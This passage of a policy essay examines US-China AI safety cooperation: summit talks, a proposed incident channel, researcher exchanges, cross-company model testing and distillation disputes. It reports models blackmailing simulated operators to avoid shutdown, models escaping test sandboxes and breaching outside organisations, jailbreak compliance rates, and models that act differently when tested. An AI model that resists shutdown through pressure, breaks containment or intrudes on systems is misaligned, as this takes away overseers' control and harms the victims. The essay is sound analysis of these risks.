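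Workshops transfer the least tacit knowledge, but participants can still pass on a valuable warning to people who know the subject well, as American and Russian weapon scientists did about the solvent for removing explosive. Engineers also learn whom to call when something goes wrong.

Collins's study of lasers suggests that rivals may not need to exchange researchers for long periods. He traced twelve links through which laboratories had learned to build a laser, and only four involved somebody moving for a long period. The others relied on visits and telephone calls, often several, because the first attempt after a visit tended to fail. The learners already knew about lasers, just as American and Chinese researchers both know a lot about AI. Safety software should also be easier to copy than a laser, because an engineer can run the same code on the same open model.

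The United States and China could test this cheaply. One side would send the other written instructions for detecting cheating by an AI agent, and both would try them on the same older model. If their results agreed, the instructions would be enough. If not, a few engineers could meet for a week to find out what the instructions had left out.

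## What do AI rivals exchange now, and what could make it last?

By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to keep talking about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents, but there was no public sign that either had given the other any safety research. Researchers in the two countries share far more by publishing their work, and rival American companies have tested each other's models. Few of these exchanges rest on a written agreement with clear duties, so most could stop quickly.

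### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need for them. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology, and the meeting produced no joint statement. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. The Geneva delegations never held a second round. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts.

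Presidents Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, but their governments described it differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to stop criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the strongest models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The Chinese foreign ministry said on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between the two governments (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). In July, Chow reported that few details had followed (2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

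Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. China's commerce ministry later called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had already held AI talks in Geneva.

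The leaders met in Washington that week, and afterwards both governments published lists of what they had agreed. The Chinese foreign ministry's list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), includes an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House listed the same two items. The Chinese list uses the term "AI" throughout, but *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reports that the American list also includes an agreement to call the subject "Super Intelligence" instead.

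Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) contrasts this with Bessent's proposal for a formal channel and with Xi's call, hours later, to keep AI under human control.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi asked for more coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. It does not mention the incident channel or military AI. Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). On the same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)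 reported that he had rejected global regulation.

Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, when he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Elsewhere in the same interview, he spoke only of "major" military actions. A drone that chose its own target in a small border clash would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, did not find the agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

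| Meeting in 2026 | What the governments wrote down | What officials only said |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No formal agreement on AI | The countries would start a dialogue, with a protocol against misuse by non-state groups |
| Washington, September | A dialogue and an incident channel, on both governments' lists | The channel would cover threats to national security |
| Shenzhen, November | China's account: coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control | "Joint guardrails", and human involvement in military decisions |

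Trump and Xi expect to meet next in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. It is unclear whether officials held the separate AI session promised in both lists for November, or whether the governments counted the Shenzhen summit as that session.

### Do the governments share any safety research?

The September agreement covers warnings and an exchange of views, but it does not commit either side to share safety tests, methods or results. A government learns from a warning that something has gone wrong, but safety research would help it understand why or prevent the same thing from happening again.

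Bessent came closest to promising research in a speech on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. That would be safety research if it meant sharing a particular test with instructions for running it, but it could also mean two officials describing their policies. Officials may have exchanged something in private, but Bessent presented the military agreement as a major achievement of the trip and would probably have mentioned any shared testing methods too.

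Even the exchange of warnings is still only planned. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Earlier hotlines between the two countries have often failed when most needed. Lim and Kok recall that U.S. officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after U.S. aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

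Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the two sides could use an incident channel without first trusting each other, because both are vulnerable to the same accidents. He is probably right that they could start one this way, but using it requires a little more trust, because a government that reports a dangerous failure also reveals a weakness.

Some Americans support the talks as a way to learn about China's weaknesses. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in Beijing, told an audience in July that dialogue shows the United States where Chinese AI is going and where it fails. Chow quotes her asking whether Americans wanted to lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". That argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it would give a Chinese official who read it good reason to say as little as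 possible.

China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes two more modest ways to begin. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, proposed "selective sharing": officials would begin with limited information about incidents, including ones already in the news, and add more as they went along. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggested technical discussion of three problems:

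- how to measure the risk that people lose control of a model
- how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test
- how to build sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain a model during testing

In the summer of 2026, both countries gained a reason to discuss sandboxes. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot acted outside the limits of their tests. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three outside organisations in July alone. Officials could begin by comparing which barriers failed, without discussing how anyone trained the models.

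### What passes between researchers

Independent experts from the two countries have met more regularly than their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior Chinese and Western computer scientists since 2023. At their 2024 meeting in Beijing, the scientists agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and deceiving its developers. A dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University has covered AI and national security since 2019. Its participants have worked on a shared glossary because translators had been using the same words for different ideas.

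Business and policy experts hold dialogues too. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2026) records an October 2025 round in which they discussed semiconductors and AI and recommended more contact between the governments about the digital economy.

These meetings let people try out ideas that officials cannot yet propose. Participants may know a lot about safety, but they cannot promise that a company will report an accident or that a government will answer a call. Chan thinks an official dialogue matters mainly because Chinese participants need approval from senior leaders before they can say much.

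Academics exchange actual research publicly. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2023*, the number of AI papers with both American and Chinese authors roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021. The total was about 2.5 times that of the next most productive pair of countries, Britain and China, but it grew by only 2.1 per cent from 2020 to 2021.

The magazine WIRED made a more recent count at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. In 2024, 134 of 4,497 papers (about 3.0 per cent) had authors at institutions in both countries. In 2025, 141 of 5,290 did (about 2.7 per cent). Neither count separates safety research from the rest, so they don't show how much safety work the two countries do together. Counting joint papers also misses most of what researchers learn from each other, since anyone can read a published paper.

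Rivals also share knowledge by publishing models. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September that his staff had tried to use closed American models to defend the company against OpenAI's agents in July. The models' safeguards blocked the work, so his staff turned to an open Chinese model, Roytburg reports. A Chinese company had helped contain an American AI accident without either government arranging it.

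### How rival companies tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran the best-known exchange between leading AI companies. Each applied its own safety tests to the other's public models and published the results that August. They used the ordinary developer interface, but each relaxed some external filters that would have interfered with the tests. Neither shared model weights or training methods.

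Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, mostly in invented situations where a model could act as an agent. It looked for flattery, attempts at self-preservation, help with misuse and efforts to escape human oversight. It found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models in most respects. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with drugs, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail their simulated operators to avoid being shut down.

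OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 put the developer's instructions above a user's, resisted jailbreaks, invented facts or schemed against the people using them. The Claude models respected the developer's instructions well but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On one set of factual questions they refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, so they made few mistakes but were less useful. OpenAI's models answered more questions and got more of them wrong.

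Each company knew its own models better and had built its tests around them, so the comparisons were not exact. Still, a rival had looked for problems that the developer might have missed. Because the companies published the results, developers in China could read them too.

Around the start of August that same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general use of Claude, saying OpenAI's staff had broken terms that forbid using the model to build a competing product. It said it would keep access open for safety evaluation and comparing performance. In effect, the companies protected safety testing from a commercial dispute, and the American and Chinese governments would also need to protect it from their own disputes.

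In 2026 the two companies came close to an agreement to stress-test each other's public models. A lasting agreement would improve on a single trial, but a company's most serious problems may appear first in unreleased models, where tests of public models would not find them.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that American AI companies founded in 2023, handles more sensitive exchanges. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats from attackers and capabilities that might endanger the public. The members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no Chinese company. They do not publish most of what they share, so outsiders cannot judge how much the agreement has achieved.

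American and Chinese companies have no similar arrangement. Americans can still test Chinese models whose weights are public. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The Commerce Department presented this as a reason not to rely on Chinese AI. DeepSeek had no part in the test, though it could have used the findings to fix its model. Chinese researchers cannot examine closed American models as thoroughly, because they cannot obtain the weights and the leading companies restrict access from China.

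### Did Chinese companies copy American models?

American companies restrict that access partly because they believe Chinese developers have used it for distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

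That September, three American agencies made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies and added that the companies had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness". China rejected this.

Ordinary use would not easily explain large numbers of coordinated accounts. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and outsiders cannot easily check its account records. Proof that a company collected answers also doesn't show how much those answers improved its model. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models' benchmark scores were about 15 per cent behind American ones early in 2026 and 3 per cent behind by October. Copying may have helped narrow the gap, but better engineering and the open exchange of research may have helped too.

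The dispute matters for safety because testing a model requires the same kind of access as copying it. A Chinese laboratory that put 2,000 questions to an American model five times each would need 10,000 exchanges, less than a tenth of the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek and less than a thousandth of the total. An American company could allow that many exchanges and block the rest.

A limit would not remove the danger, since a few well-chosen answers can be valuable. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) greatly improved an open Chinese model's mathematical reasoning with only 1,000 examples, using reasoning generated by one of Google's models. A company could reduce the risk by hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning and choosing the questions jointly with the tester. It could also run the Chinese laboratory's test itself and return only the scores, but then the Chinese researchers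 would have to trust it to run the test honestly.

The accusations have led American competitors to cooperate more closely. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the Frontier Model Forum to tell one another about attempts to copy their models.

### Writing the agreement down

Roosevelt's private promises to Churchill were of little use after Roosevelt died because the officials who had to honour them did not know about them. A published text would reduce that risk. The September lists are a start, but each government published its own, and neither list set out any duties beyond creating the dialogue and the channel.

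A more detailed text could specify which incidents each side must report, how soon, to which office and with what information. Neither government seems eager for one. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and China has objected to safety measures that might stop it from catching up. A short agreement limited to incident reports would be easier for both to accept than rules on how companies develop AI.

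The United States and China already have a legal basis for scientific cooperation, but it is little help with AI. They signed a Science and Technology Agreement in 1979 and renewed it for five years in December 2024. To address American fears about technology transfer, the renewed agreement covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies. American officials would therefore probably need a separate agreement for AI safety, or an amendment naming the permitted subjects.

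### Should Congress have a say?

Congress passed the 1946 Atomic Energy Act without knowing what Roosevelt had promised. A president would find it harder to keep a similar agreement from Congress today, because the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the executive branch to send Congress the texts of international agreements. Since 2023, the law has also covered important non-binding agreements.

A president can make many agreements without Congress's consent, but the next president can drop them, and Congress can refuse to pay for them even if it was informed. Since 2011, American spending laws have barred NASA from cooperating directly with China unless it first meets strict conditions, including certifying that the work poses no risk of technology transfer. Congress could pass a similar rule for AI in a single paragraph, especially if members learned of an exchange from a newspaper.

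The civil nuclear cooperation agreement that the United States and China signed in 1985 went through Congress and lasted until the two governments replaced it with a new one in 2015. Congress allowed it to enter into force but blocked nuclear exports until the president certified that China had met conditions on the spread of nuclear weapons, which took until 1998. The agreement survived the Cox Report the following year, when the weapons laboratories' exchange collapsed. Congressional consent was not the only cause of its survival, since reactor sales gave American companies a reason to support it. The agreement also did not guarantee much trade, since Washington could still tighten its nuclear export rules for China, as it did in 2018.

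Thirteen years would be far too long for AI. Congress could instead authorise a small exchange, such as incident reports and tests on public models, and require a new vote before officials added anything more sensitive. Members who had campaigned against China would still find this difficult to vote for. In China, approval by the Communist Party's leaders matters much more than a vote in the legislature, so legislative consent would mainly protect the exchange from policy changes in Washington.

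### Who would run the exchange?

The wartime Combined Policy Committee met rarely, and its smaller technical subcommittee did much of the routine work. The AI talks have no publicly known equivalent of that subcommittee. Bessent and He, who lead the talks, are both mainly responsible for economic policy. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the September discussions as part of trade consultations. This arrangement gives AI the attention of powerful officials, but they also have tariffs and minerals to negotiate, so a trade dispute could easily lead them to cancel a meeting about AI.

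A better model for rivals may be the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of dangerous encounters between their ships. It set rules for ships and aircraft operating near each other and required the two navies to review them every year. Officers kept up these reviews through some of the worst years of the Cold War. They could discuss a near-collision without first settling larger disputes, and both navies had crews to protect.

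An AI committee of engineers authorized to discuss a short list of subjects could meet every three months. The American members could come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. China has no exact equivalent, but several of its leading institutes work together in the China AI Safety and Development Association. Chinese officials might distrust the American centre because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces chip export controls. The Americans might suspect that the Chinese members would report everything to their companies. Regular meetings would not remove these suspicions, but the engineers would at least learn whom to contact.

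### What counts as an incident?

Truman and Attlee signed a promise of "full and effective cooperation" in 1945 and disagreed about its meaning within months. The term "AI incident" could cause a similar dispute. An American official might take it to mean a model that escapes its test environment, while a Chinese official might also count a chatbot that spreads political rumours. The disagreement over "AI" and "Super Intelligence" is harmless by comparison, unless one side later argues that "super intelligence" covers only models more powerful than today's.

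The governments could avoid much of this by defining incidents by what happened rather than by how serious someone thought it was. For example, each might have to report within 24 hours if a model gained unauthorized access to a computer system belonging to someone outside the company. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly meet this definition, but a model giving a user bad advice would not.

A firm definition would also have drawbacks. It would cover an intelligence agency's use of AI to break into a foreign network, which no government would report, so the agreement would have to exclude deliberate state operations. A government could then hide an accident by calling it an operation, but it would be admitting, at least to itself, that it was responsible for the attack.

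### Third countries and leaks

Washington and Beijing each have reason to worry that the other's partners might see what it sends, as American officials worried about Britain's 1942 agreement with the Soviet Union. China leads the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it launched with 29 countries in July 2026, and the United States shares intelligence and AI test results with its allies.

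The wartime partners needed each other's consent before sharing information with a third party. That rule would suit a sensitive test but could dangerously delay a warning. If a Chinese model were attacking hospitals in Brazil, American officials should not have to wait for Beijing's permission to tell the Brazilians. The two governments could let the recipient pass on anything a victim needed to protect itself, while keeping the sender's technical details confidential.

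The response to leaks is perhaps the hardest part to negotiate, because each government would have to plan for the other's bad behaviour before an exchange began. Fuchs's arrest ended the talks on an atomic partnership in 1950, and the Cox Report ended contact between the American and Chinese weapons laboratories. In both cases, officials had no agreed way to deal with the suspected leak separately from work that was still useful.

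The present talks have continued despite some bad news. Bessent and He met twelve days after the American agencies accused the six Chinese companies, and Trump met Xi three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. This may show that both leaders want the talks, but neither side had much to lose in them. An exchange of valuable research would be a much easier target for its opponents.

The governments could agree that a suspected leak would suspend exchanges only on the subject concerned, for perhaps 60 days, while engineers from both sides examined the evidence. Incident warnings would continue during the suspension. But the evidence of copying is usually a company's records of suspicious accounts, and showing them to China would reveal how the company detects copiers. One government might also keep making new accusations to prolong the suspension. Limiting how often either government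 could use the same evidence would help a little, but no procedure could stop a government from ending the exchange if it wanted to.

### Companies hold most of the knowledge

The American government depends on private companies to tell it what their models have done. Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the proposed alert system did not involve the private sector.

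Some companies say they want to take part. On 23 September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, addressed the UN Security Council. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He would then develop ways to verify them, and only after that build a global alert system. The US and China have started with the alerts. These are easier to agree on, but without verification neither government can tell whether the other's silence means nothing has happened.

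American law would not give Washington all the information it needed. California requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Those reports don't go to the federal officials who would contact Beijing, and 15 days is too slow for an attack that spreads in hours. The Trump administration also reviews some models before release, under an arrangement the German Marshall Fund calls nominally voluntary, but reviewers cannot see what goes wrong after release.

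Chinese authorities probably have an advantage here. Rules in force since November 2025 require most network operators to report a serious cybersecurity incident within four hours. The rules cover network attacks and failures, not every kind of AI misbehaviour, and a company may still hide an embarrassing accident. But if a Chinese model broke into another company's systems, officials in Beijing could expect to hear about it the same day.

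An American company might fear that its report would pass from Washington to Beijing and then to a Chinese competitor. Congress could address this fear by requiring companies to report quickly to one federal office and letting that office send abroad only the date, the type of system, the damage and what victims should do. Companies would keep control of their training methods, and officials would not have to decide during an emergency what was secret. Without such a law, the American official responsible for warning China might learn of the next accident from the news.
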